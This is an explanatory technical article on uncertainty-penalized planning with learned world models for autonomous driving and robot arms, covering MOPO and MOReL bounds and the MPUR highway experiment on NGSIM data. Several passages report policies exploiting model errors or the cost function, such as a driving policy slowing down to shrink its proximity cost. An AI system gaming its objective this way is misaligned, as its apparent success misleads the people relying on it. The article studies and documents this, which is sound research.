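# Uncertainty-penalized planning in autonomous driving and robot manipulation

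## Planning with a penalty on model uncertainty

Uncertainty-penalized planning controls robots and vehicles using a learned model that predicts the results of each possible action. The planner penalizes actions when the model has little data behind its predictions, so the plans it chooses stay close to situations covered by the training data. Researchers have applied the method to cars in traffic and to robot arms.

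The learned model is usually called a *world model*. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. In driving, it is typically a neural network that takes the current state (the car's position and speed, the vehicles around it) and an action (steer, brake) and outputs the next state. Feeding each predicted state back in with another action produces an imagined sequence called a *rollout*.

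Rollouts have two main uses. Engineers can train a *policy*, a function that maps each state straight to an action, by adjusting it until its rollouts score well. Or the robot can search for a good plan while it is running. The standard way to do this is *model-predictive control* (MPC), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, adopted for their simulated robots: the controller optimizes a short sequence of actions, executes only the first one, and plans again from wherever that has left it. Either way something has to score the rollouts. Here that is a task cost, and lower is better. (Much of the literature uses a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign flipped.)

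### Why optimization finds the model's errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the world model's cost estimates are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 0.25 below the true cost, because the planner has picked the plan whose cost is most underestimated. The gap grows as the planner compares more plans.

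Neural networks make this problem worse still, since their errors are not spread evenly. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, illustrate this with several curves fitted to the same few points. The curves agree where there are points and diverge elsewhere. A search over enough actions will reach the regions without data, and if one of the arbitrary predictions there happens to score well under the planner's objective, the search returns the actions that led to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, makes the same argument for both planners and trained policies.

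Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a planner or controller chooses actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a video game, entirely inside a learned model of the game. The controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs go out as they formed. With the least random version of the model, it survived an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100 in the model, but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. When they made the model more random, the average fell to 918 in the model and rose to 1,092 in the real game. Planners also exploit models of physical tasks. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner that had to get a ball into a cup often tried to pass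 it through the bottom.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable when it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves, for worlds with finitely many states and actions, that if a model's ranking of policies differs from the true one at all, it reverses at least one pair. The proof requires a rich enough set of policies and excludes trivial cases in which every policy scores the same. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. The reversal may be tiny, but the paper's bound on its size grows with how far ahead the system plans. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a largest one-step model error of δ, the simple form of the bound allows reversals on the order of 100δ at an effective horizon of 10 steps and 10,000δ at 100 steps.

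Short plans and frequent replanning should help even without a penalty, and there is some evidence that they do. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences, which the paper tentatively attributes to a short horizon and replanning at every step. This is only one easy task, but it suggests that a planner without a penalty won't necessarily fail.

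Exploitation also tends to correct itself when the robot can practise, because the plan that looked too good fails when tried and the failure goes into the training data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends collecting more real data wherever the planner exploits the model, then retraining. A car cannot reasonably learn about collisions by having them, but recorded traffic is plentiful, which makes it attractive to train on recordings alone. This setting is known as *offline* learning. No plan is then tried in the real world during training. As Henaff and colleagues point out, errors that practice would have exposed stay in the model and are first tested when the policy drives.

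### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to estimate one of them

The penalty targets *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If the planner's own car is sliding sideways across two lanes, for example, the model's predictions are probably uncertain because no car in the recordings did that. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. The driver ahead may or may not change lanes, and even ten thousand recordings of similar drivers would not show which will happen. Penalizing both kinds would make the car too cautious in ordinary traffic.

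One common estimator of model uncertainty is *ensemble disagreement*. Chua and colleagues trained five networks on the same task, each on its own random resample of the data. The networks' predictions agree near the training data and diverge far from it, so the spread between them serves as the estimate. Chua and colleagues also explain that a single network that outputs its own error bars is no substitute, because those error bars take arbitrary values for unfamiliar inputs.

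The other estimator uses *dropout*, a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained this way approximates a Bayesian model, one that carries a probability distribution over its own parameters. In practice one leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the network K times with different random masks, and measures how much the answers vary. In the notation of Henaff and colleagues, with d the number of quantities in the predicted state,

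U = Σⱼ₌₁..d Var(f₁(s, a)ⱼ, …, f_K(s, a)ⱼ),

where f₁ to f_K are the masked copies of the network, s is the state and a the action. Dropout needs only one trained network. The cost of an ensemble grows in proportion to its size, which Zidan and colleagues list as a serious burden for world models with billions of parameters.

Neither estimate has natural units. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, calibrated both on data from a simulated four-legged robot. After the same warm-up training on the same data, the typical uncertainty two steps ahead was 0.083 when dropout switched off units with probability 0.1, and more than four times as large, 0.385, when the probability was 0.8. An engineer can therefore infer little about the right penalty weight for one estimator from a weight tuned for another.

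There are deeper doubts about whether these numbers measure what the penalty needs:

- The textbook definition holds that more data removes epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no quantity of data from the situations of use removes it, while a single observation obtained by another route does. Something similar may hold for driving, where another year of footage from the same traffic camera could teach a model nothing about cars on the verge.
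- The split between the two kinds is shaky in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites an ensemble of image classifiers whose aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated.
- The estimates can be too low. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show that a model's systematic bias inflates the aleatoric estimate and deflates the epistemic one. If five networks make the same mistake, they do not disagree about it.

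The last point probably matters most for safety, because an optimizer will favor states where the cost and the uncertainty are both wrongly low. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concluded in 2021 that ensembles were not enough to prevent exploitation, and Zidan and colleagues still list calibration as an open problem.

### Where the caution enters

The simplest form of the method replaces the task cost C with C + λU, where U is the model uncertainty. The weight λ sets how much a unit of uncertainty counts relative to a unit of task cost. Designers can add caution about uncertainty in three places.

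When the penalty is applied during policy training, the policy learns to keep the sum of C + λU low over its rollouts. MPUR, the 2019 method of Henaff and colleagues, works this way, as does MOPO, which Zidan and colleagues present as a standard method for offline learning. MOPO subtracts λ times the uncertainty from the reward, where the uncertainty is typically the largest standard deviation across the ensemble. After training, the robot runs only the policy, which is fast. However, changing λ requires retraining, and if another driver forces the car into an unfamiliar position, nothing on board detects that it is unfamiliar.

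In online planning, the controller computes C + λU for each candidate plan every time it replans. The uncertainty estimator has to run on board in real time, but engineers can adjust λ without retraining anything. Henaff and colleagues describe an early related method, a 2017 drone controller that chose from a fixed set of actions by weighing speed, predicted chance of collision and uncertainty about that prediction. Using an ensemble inside MPC does not by itself penalize uncertainty. Chua and colleagues average the predicted reward over their five networks and subtract nothing for disagreement, so two plans with the same average score the same even if the networks agree on one and disagree on the other.

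A designer can also forbid unfamiliar states. MOReL, another offline method in the survey by Zidan and colleagues, ends an imagined rollout as soon as it leaves the region the data cover, however low its predicted cost. Sometimes every available plan will leave that region, so the system needs a fallback. A less strict method scores each plan by the highest cost any ensemble member predicts. RAMBO-RL goes further and trains an adversarial world model to make the policy perform as badly as the data plausibly allow, so it needs no explicit uncertainty estimate. Worst-case scoring ignores disagreement that doesn't affect the cost. If the networks differ only about a lorry far behind, U rises but the worst-case cost hardly changes.

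### A worked example

Suppose a car's planner is comparing two plans. Plan A has a predicted task cost of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 6, and plan B has a predicted task cost of 0.13 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Without a penalty, the planner chooses A. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, A's total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.05 and B's is 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.33, so the planner chooses B. The choice changes from A to B at a λ of about 0.014, where 0.05 + 6λ = 0.13 + 0.4λ.

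The two costs and B's uncertainty are averages that Henaff and colleagues reported for a policy trained without the penalty and one trained with it. The unpenalized policy's actual uncertainty was 1081.2, but the example uses 6 to keep the arithmetic readable.

In a made-up plan C, the car stays behind a slow lorry. The plan's cost is 0.60 because the car arrives late, and its uncertainty is 0.05 because the recordings contain many cars behind lorries.

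| Penalty weight λ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 0.33 | 0.625 | B |
| 2 | 12.05 | 0.93 | 0.70 | C |

Above a λ of about 1.34, the car never overtakes. The formula doesn't determine which of these weights is right, so designers generally have to find out by testing. Zymla and colleagues saw the same tradeoff when they trained walking policies for their simulated robot. A larger λ lowered both the uncertainty of the states the policy visited and the policy's imagined reward. The gap between imagined and simulated reward also shrank, so the predictions were more accurate, but that doesn't necessarily mean the robot walked better.

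### What to measure

Three outcomes matter in judging the method: off-distribution excursions, collisions, and task success. An *off-distribution excursion* is a period when the car or arm is in states unlike those in the training data. *Task success* means that the car reached its destination or the arm placed the object.

Familiarity, safety and task success do not always go together. Highway recordings contain plenty of tailgating, so a model trained on them will have low uncertainty about tailgating, and the penalty will barely discourage it. The penalty can also discourage safe but unfamiliar actions, such as swerving onto an empty hard shoulder, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. A car that never moves avoids collisions but doesn't complete its task, while a robot arm may complete its task by a route that no demonstration took. Some studies include one outcome in the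 definition of another. Henaff and colleagues, for example, count a run as a success only if the car reaches the end of the road without hitting anything or leaving the road.

Excursions are the hardest of the three to measure without bias. Independent evidence has to come from outside the training objective, such as the distance to the nearest recorded state or the output of a detector that was not used in training. The world model's own uncertainty, U, is the most convenient measure, but the penalty trains the policy to lower it, so a lower U is mainly evidence that the optimizer works.

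Results also depend on how the system is tested. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what it sees next, so small errors can build up as they would on the road. Driving simulators differ in how other road users behave. Under *log replay*, they repeat their recorded movements and ignore the tested car, while *reactive traffic* responds to it. Henaff and colleagues chose replay because realistic reactions would require human-like driving policies for the other cars, which they did not have. They thought replay probably made the task harder, since replayed cars do nothing to avoid a crash. But replay could also make a cautious policy look better than it is. The recorded traffic was flowing around a human driver, so the replay contains a gap that moves along that driver's path. A penalty that keeps the car close to recorded behaviour may keep it in that gap.

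The evidence starts with mathematical guarantees and simulated driving on highways, in cities and in a navigation task where the penalty did not reduce collisions. Trials on physical vehicles come next, followed by robot manipulation in simulation and on real arms, and then the more limited evidence from deployed systems.

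## What the mathematics guarantees

Under certain conditions, a penalized policy will do at least as well in the real world as its penalized score in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved this for offline training in *MOPO*. They use rewards rather than costs, so the policy maximizes r − λu, where r is the reward for a step and u estimates the model's error at that step. The proof concerns the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

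### From one-step errors to a lower bound

Let W_j be the expected return of a fixed policy that runs for its first j steps in the world model and for all later steps in the real world. W₀ is then the true return, and as j grows, W_j approaches the return the model predicts. The gap between the predicted and true returns is therefore the sum of the changes from W₀ to W₁, from W₁ to W₂, and so on.

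Each of those changes comes from a single step, which happens in the world in one case and in the model in the other. Everything before that step is the same, and everything after it happens in the real world. If V(s) is the policy's expected real-world return from state s onwards, the effect of the step is

G(s, a) = E[V(s′), s′ from the model] − E[V(s′), s′ from the world].

Adding up the steps gives

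model return − true return = γ · Σₜ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the states and actions come from rollouts in the model. Nothing so far is approximate.

V is unknown, since computing it would require the real world. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let D be the *total variation distance* between the model's predicted distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Then |G| is at most D/(1 − γ). More generally, |G| is at most cD, where the constant c depends on the range of V.

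The last step assumes an estimator u that is at least as large as D for every state and action. Setting λ = γc then gives

true return ≥ Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ)].

An engineer can compute the right-hand side from the model alone, and training the policy to maximize it raises a lower bound on the true return.

Yu and colleagues also compare the trained policy with any other policy π. If training finds the policy with the highest penalized return, that policy's true return is at most 2λε below π's, where ε is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the model's estimate of π's return may be too low by λε, and the penalty subtracts another λε. If π is the behavior of the recorded drivers, ε should be small, so the trained policy should do at least about as well as they did.

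### Checking the constants

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, c is 10 and λ is 9, which matches the paper's formula, c = r_max/(1 − γ). But the paper allows rewards from −r_max to r_max, so V runs from −10 to 10, and c should be 20 and λ should be 18. The constant is wrong because the paper's appendix equates two versions of total variation, one of which is twice the other, but the argument still holds.

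Suppose a policy earns 0.9 per step in the model, for a return of 9, but the model misses a 5% chance at each step that the car gets stuck for good and earns nothing more. D is then 0.05, the penalty is 0.45 per step, and the lower bound is 4.5. The true return is 0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.2. The bound holds, but it is well below the true return because it assumes getting stuck could reduce the return by 10, when it actually reduces it by about 6.2. A second policy that earns 0.7 per step with a model error of 0.01 has a lower bound of 6.1. Adding the penalty would therefore make training choose the second policy instead of the first.

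The bound quickly becomes useless as errors grow. At λ = 9, an error above 0.11 makes the penalty larger than the largest possible reward. A car that acts ten times a second and plans about ten seconds ahead needs a discount of roughly 0.99. This raises λ to 99, where an error of just over 0.01 has the same effect.

Total variation can also be large when the physical error is small. If the model and the world are both deterministic, a 1 mm error in a robot arm's predicted position gives D its maximum value of 1. Yu and colleagues offer a version that measures error as a distance instead. It requires a limit on how fast V changes between nearby states, and they say this limit is generally impossible to verify in their setting. Near a collision, the limit would have to be very high, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash.

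### MOReL's halting state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, uses a different construction. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most a threshold α. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT and stays there, receiving a low reward at every step. The theorem sets that reward to the lowest possible value.

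If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount is 0.9, and the model makes no errors about the starting state, a policy's return in this altered model can exceed its true return by at most 180α, or 1.8 if α is 0.01. This bound includes the factor of 2 that is missing from MOPO's constant.

How much return this caution loses depends on how soon a good policy would leave the known region. Halting can turn a return of 10 into −10, and that loss is discounted by the time until the halt. The trained policy could lose about 2.4 if the best policy would enter unknown territory after 20 steps, and about 16 if it would do so after two. Kidambi and colleagues also constructed a case where any offline method must lose roughly this much, so a better algorithm can't remove the problem in general.

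MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward on the other side is high enough. MOReL ends the rollout as soon as it enters an unfamiliar state, so the policy's behavior depends on the reward assigned for ending there. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction with a reward of zero after termination. That discourages a walking robot from entering unfamiliar states, because it would lose the positive rewards it earns for speed. In a driving task with only negative rewards, though, ending the rollout would give the best available return, so the policy would learn to enter unfamiliar states.

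In practice, nobody can guarantee α. Kidambi and colleagues instead measure the largest disagreement between any two of four networks and treat everything above a tuned threshold as unknown. They varied the threshold on a simulated one-legged hopper:

| Threshold, relative to the largest disagreement in the data | Return in the altered model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
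| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The altered model gave a lower bound at the two stricter settings and an overestimate at the other two. Too much caution was also worse here than none. These results come from a simulated hopper, although researchers later tried MOReL on a physical arm.

### Whether any estimator bounds the error

Both proofs need a valid bound on the model's error wherever the policy might go, and no known estimator for neural networks provides one. Ensemble disagreement misses any mistake the networks share. In the worked example, if u were 0.01 where the true error was 0.05, the formula would give a "lower bound" of 8.1 for a policy whose true return is 6.2.

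Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty as the largest standard deviation that any of their networks outputs for the next state, and they acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". Their simulated robots move deterministically, so any spread in the predictions reflects a shortcoming of the model. In traffic, the same number would also include aleatoric uncertainty about other drivers. Yu and colleagues also chose λ by trial rather than taking it from the theorem, and settled on values between 0.5 and 5.

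They then compared penalties on four simulated locomotion tasks. In two, the robot had to perform the task it had been learning in the recordings. In the other two, the task was new. A running cheetah had to jump, and a four-legged "ant" that had run straight ahead had to run at a 30° angle. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the return over six training runs.

| Penalty | Cheetah, running | Walker, walking | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
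|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Learned variance (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

On the running task, the penalty made the runs more consistent but didn't change the average return. It had a much larger effect on the new tasks. The size of the effect on jumping is uncertain, because MBPO, the unpenalized method that MOPO modifies, averaged 2,971 there. Penalizing by learned variance also produced a higher return on jumping than penalizing by the true error, so a more accurate u doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. The penalty also didn't make up for missing data. When Yu and colleagues tested the ant on running at 90° to its recorded direction,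 its average return was −503.

Another result from the same paper is hard to reconcile with the theorem. On a hopper dataset that included expert runs, a policy that only imitated the data scored 112, where 100 is expert performance, while MOPO scored 24. The imitator should stay close to the data and have a small ε, so MOPO should have roughly matched it. Either u was too small, λ was too low, or training failed to find the best penalized policy.

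Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reran MOPO on that dataset and then searched automatically for better settings. The score rose from 25 to 106 with the same kind of estimator. The search raised λ from 1 to 39, lengthened the rollouts from 5 steps to 43 and increased the number of networks from 7 to 12. Since all three changed together, the higher λ may not account for the whole gain, but the original weight was probably much too low.

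An engineer can't easily repeat such a search on a car. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that offline methods in practice are still allowed a limited number of test runs in the real environment. For a car, those runs would mean driving with bad policies too.

Lu and colleagues also tested how closely six estimators follow the true error. In their hardest test, they trained policies without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined steps in the true simulator. The standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.79 on the hopper, the same as on ordinary unseen data. On the cheetah, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61, so this estimator was least reliable there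 when a policy was exploiting the model. Even a perfect rank correlation would not establish a bound, because an estimator can rank every error correctly and still be ten times too small.

The same estimator was better at detecting model errors than unfamiliar states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Lu and colleagues measured 0.90 for identifying the largest tenth of errors and 0.79 for identifying the tenth of steps farthest from the data. The estimator gave some distant states low uncertainty. This is fine if the model is accurate there, but it means a policy can move far from the data and still keep its penalty low.

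Benechehab and colleagues, by contrast, found that their ensemble overestimated its own error on held-out recordings of the hopper. They replaced it with a single model that predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, each using the parts already predicted. The resulting policies scored much higher on three of four datasets (67 against 14 on one), though with only three training runs each. Overestimating the error keeps the lower bound valid but makes the policy more cautious than necessary. An ensemble that overestimates its error on familiar data may still underestimate it elsewhere.

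### A guarantee on return is not a guarantee of safety

Even if an engineer had a valid u, the guarantee would apply to the average return, so it would cover collisions only to the extent that the reward accounts for them. For example, suppose the car earns 1 for each step it drives and nothing after a crash. With a discount of 0.9, a policy that is certain to crash after 50 steps (five seconds at ten steps a second) has a return of 9.95 out of a possible 10.

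Both analyses also assume that the reward function is known, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. If a car has to learn from data which situations count as dangerous, its reward predictions can be wrong, and u would have to cover those errors as well.

One could apply the theorem directly to collisions by giving a reward of −1 for a crash, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else. The return is then minus the probability of a crash, with later crashes discounted. V now lies between −1 and 0, so at a discount of 0.9 the required λ is only 0.9. With a valid u of 0.01 at every step, the theorem guarantees that the true discounted crash probability exceeds the model's prediction by at most nine percentage points, which is far too weak a guarantee for a car.

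If the recordings contain thousands of passes through a busy junction where drivers often pull out without looking, the model may predict the danger accurately. With u at 0.001 and λ at 9, the penalty is only 0.009 per step, so any reason to slow down has to come from the task reward. If that reward counts only travel time, the policy will go through fast, and the guarantee of a high return will be correct.

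An empty car park that appears in none of the recordings has the reverse problem. If u is 0.3 there, the penalty is 2.7 per step, more than any reward the car could earn, even though there is nothing to hit. MOReL would treat driving into the car park as the worst possible outcome. Neither method violates its theorem in either place, because model error and danger are different quantities. A navigation experiment later measured a mismatch between uncertainty and collision risk.

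## The 2019 highway experiment: a driving policy trained in a learned traffic model

Both theorems require an uncertainty estimate that bounds the model's error, which dropout doesn't provide. A rough estimate might still work in practice, and Henaff and colleagues tested this for driving in 2019, a year before MOPO and MOReL appeared. Their method, MPUR (model-predictive policy with uncertainty regularization), learned from recordings of dense highway traffic. The best version completed about three quarters of its test drives, while the policy without the uncertainty penalty failed all of them.

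### Forty-five minutes on Interstate 80

The recordings come from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) program, a US government effort to collect detailed traffic data. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on top of a 30-story building filmed about 500 meters of highway in Emeryville, California, on April 13, 2005. The stretch has six lanes and an onramp. The footage covers three 15-minute periods between 4:00 and 5:30 p.m., while congestion was building. Software extracted every vehicle's position for each tenth of a second of footage. The data is still publicly available through the ITS DataHub's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Open Data* page.

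Henaff and colleagues obtained 5,596 car trajectories from this footage, with about 2 million transitions from one time step to the next. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% (about 560 cars) for testing.

Nobody recorded the drivers' pedal and steering inputs, so the team inferred each action from the car's movement. An action is two numbers, the change in speed and the change in direction from one step to the next, which makes it sensitive to tracking errors. *Act to Reason* (2021), which models drivers on the same stretch of road, reports that the velocity and acceleration data are so noisy that they need to be reconstructed. Independent errors of 1 cm in positions a tenth of a second apart produce acceleration errors of about 2.4 m/s², similar to firm braking.

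The state consists of a small top-down image centered on the car, 117 pixels long and 24 wide, and four numbers giving the car's position and velocity. The image's red channel shows the lane markings, the green channel shows neighboring cars as rectangles, and the blue channel shows the car itself. In total, the world model has to predict a little over 8,400 numbers at every step.

The task cost comes from the same pictures. For the *proximity cost*, a mask one lane wide covers the area around the car, and it gets longer as the car goes faster. Multiplying the mask by the green channel and taking the largest value gives the cost. The *lane cost* uses a car-sized mask and the red channel, so it rises when the car overlaps a lane marking. The total is

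C = C_proximity + 0.2 · C_lane.

Each part lies between 0 and 1, so C is at most 1.2 per step. Nothing in this cost rewards progress along the road.

### Predicting traffic without ignoring the steering

If a traffic model makes only one prediction and minimizes squared error, it averages over the possible futures, and the other cars gradually blur in its predicted images. Henaff and colleagues therefore gave their model an extra input z, a vector of random numbers that represents whatever the past and the action don't determine, such as whether the driver ahead brakes. With different values of z, the model predicts different futures, and the images stay sharp even after 200 steps.

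During training, a second network takes the actual next state as input and outputs a probability distribution for z. The model predicts the next state using a sample from that distribution. The training loss is the squared prediction error plus a penalty for differences between this distribution and a fixed bell curve, the *prior*. When the model later simulates a future, the actual next state isn't available, so z is sampled from the prior.

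This standard design has a serious flaw for planning. Because the picture is centered on the car, a slight left turn rotates everything else in it to the right. That changes many pixels at once, so a model that fails to predict the rotation has a large error. The network that receives the next state can pass the rotation through z, and training then does little to make the model learn it from the steering input. Canziani called this an information leak in a 2020 lecture, *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)*.

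Henaff and colleagues show the effect in videos on their project page. They combined the values of z inferred from one recorded drive with the actions from another. In the predictions, the car appeared to turn as it had in the first drive, so the predictions depended on z and very little on the steering. A policy can't learn to steer in such a model, because the predicted consequences of steering are wrong.

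Their remedy is *z-dropout*. At each training step, with some fixed probability, z comes from the prior instead of from the network that has seen the answer. A random z contains no information about the turn, so on those occasions the model can only predict the rotation from the action. (This is separate from the ordinary dropout behind the uncertainty estimate.)

The team trained the model for 200,000 updates without z and another 200,000 with it, predicting 20 steps ahead throughout. They kept a copy from the halfway point as a *deterministic* model, which makes a single prediction for each action.

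### The training loop

Once the world model is finished, its weights stay fixed and only the policy changes. One round of policy training goes as follows:

1. Take 20 consecutive states from a recorded trajectory, about two seconds of driving.
2. Feed them to the policy, which outputs a bell curve over accelerations and steering changes, and sample an action from it.
3. Give the states, the action and a z from the prior to the world model, which predicts the next state.
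4. Work out the proximity cost, lane cost and uncertainty of the predicted state.
5. Add the prediction to the history and repeat from step 2, for T steps in all.
6. Adjust the policy's weights to reduce the total.

The total in the last step is

Σᵢ₌₁..T [C(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) + λU(ŝₜ₊ᵢ)],

where ŝₜ₊ᵢ is the state predicted i steps ahead and λ is 0.5. Every part of the calculation is differentiable, including the variance over dropout masks. Training can therefore use *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the total to find how a small change in each policy weight would alter it. If a slight drift at step 1 would put the car across a lane marking at step 15, the cost at step 15 changes the action at step 1.

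Backpropagation is also very efficient at finding the model's mistakes, because it gives the direction in which the predicted cost falls fastest, even when the decrease comes from an error in the model.

A policy could also exploit the cost function by slowing down, because the proximity mask shrinks at lower speeds. Henaff and colleagues found that their policies sometimes slowed excessively and sped up only when another car got close. They blocked part of the gradient so that training could no longer lower the cost this way. The uncertainty penalty wouldn't necessarily have helped, because recordings of congested traffic contain many slow cars.

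### How the penalty measures uncertainty

The raw uncertainty is the summed variance over dropout masks, as defined earlier. The paper doesn't specify the number of masks, but the team's published training script, *train_MPUR.py*, uses ten.

All the masked copies receive the same z, which is how MPUR avoids penalizing the unpredictability of other drivers. Henaff and colleagues justify this by splitting the total variance of a prediction in two:

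total variance = Var over masks of (average over z) + average over masks of (Var over z).

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose the model predicts the gap to the car ahead using two masks and two values of z. If both masks predict 10 m for one z and 20 m for the other, the masks agree, so all of the variance is aleatoric. If one mask always predicts 10 m and the other always predicts 20 m, all of it is epistemic. The total variance is 25 m² in both cases, but MPUR penalizes only the second case. In practice, MPUR uses a single z instead of averaging over many, so the penalty is a noisy estimate of the first term.

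Raw uncertainty also grows as the model predicts further ahead, even for ordinary driving. A fixed scale would penalize late steps just for being late. Henaff and colleagues therefore ran the model on training data and recorded the mean μₜ and spread σₜ of the uncertainty at each rollout length t. The penalty uses

U = max(0, (U_raw − μₜ) / σₜ).

The following numbers are invented, and treat σₜ as a standard deviation:

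| Rollout step | Mean μₜ | Spread σₜ | Raw uncertainty | U | Penalty at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A raw uncertainty of 6 is unusually high for a prediction one step ahead but below average for one 20 steps ahead. Without the cut-off at zero, the formula would give −1 in the second row, and the policy would earn a bonus for being in unusually predictable states. It might then seek out an empty stretch of road just to collect the bonus.

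With the cut-off, states of average uncertainty or less carry no penalty, so they differ only in task cost. Above the average, the penalty rises quickly. The task cost can't exceed 1.2, so a predicted state whose uncertainty is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean receives a penalty as large as the task cost of the worst possible driving. The effect is somewhere between that of the plain penalty and that of MOReL's hard boundary.

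### Success rates

In each test drive, the policy controls one test car, which starts at the beginning of the road segment at its recorded speed. The other cars follow their recorded trajectories. A drive succeeds only if the car reaches the end without colliding or leaving the road. Henaff and colleagues trained each policy three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages with their reported spread.

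| Method | World model | Success (%) | Mean distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | None | 100.0 | 209.4 |
| MPUR | Random z, with z-dropout | 74.8 ± 3.0 | 171.2 ± 4.5 |
| MPUR | Random z | 71.8 ± 1.0 | 166.8 ± 2.4 |
| MPUR | Deterministic | 69.1 ± 1.6 | 162.4 ± 2.8 |
| MPER (imitation over many steps) | Deterministic | 63.7 ± 0.5 | 157.4 ± 0.7 |
| MPER (imitation over many steps) | Random z | 4.6 ± 2.1 | 70.0 ± 8.0 |
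| No action | None | 16.2 | 87.3 |
| One-step imitation | None | 7.3 ± 4.1 | 73.8 ± 7.9 |
| Value gradients, no penalty | Random z | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 17.1 ± 4.3 |
| Value gradients, no penalty | Deterministic | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 11.9 ± 4.2 |

*Value gradients* trains a policy by backpropagating through a model, as in the loop above but without the penalty U. With the deterministic model, MPUR without the penalty is exactly this method, so the rise from 0% to 69.1% is the fairest measure of the penalty's effect.

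The policies without a penalty did worse than taking no action. A car that takes no action keeps its initial speed and direction, which on a nearly straight road gets it through about one drive in six.

One-step imitation, which trains a network to copy the recorded driver's action at each moment, also did worse than doing nothing. It uses no world model, so model exploitation can't be the reason. Small errors take the car into positions that the recordings don't contain, where the network's next action is worse, and its cars often veered across lanes. Noise in the recorded actions may also have contributed.

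Even the best policy drove poorly by any practical standard. It failed on 25.2% of drives and averaged 171 m per drive, or about one failure every 680 m. The distance scale is slightly uncertain because *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 378 m for human drivers in the same environment. On that scale, the policy would fail about once every 1.2 km.

### Why the unpenalized policy failed

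Henaff and colleagues also compared what the model predicted for a policy with how that policy drove:

| | Predicted task cost | Uncertainty U | Success (%) | Mean distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| With the penalty (MPUR) | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5 | 168.8 |

The model predicted less than half the cost for the policy trained without the penalty, but that policy drove far worse in the test environment. Training with the task cost alone thus led to a policy that was better only according to the model's inaccurate predictions, which is model exploitation. The training did achieve its objective, a low predicted cost, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training without the penalty just didn't work.

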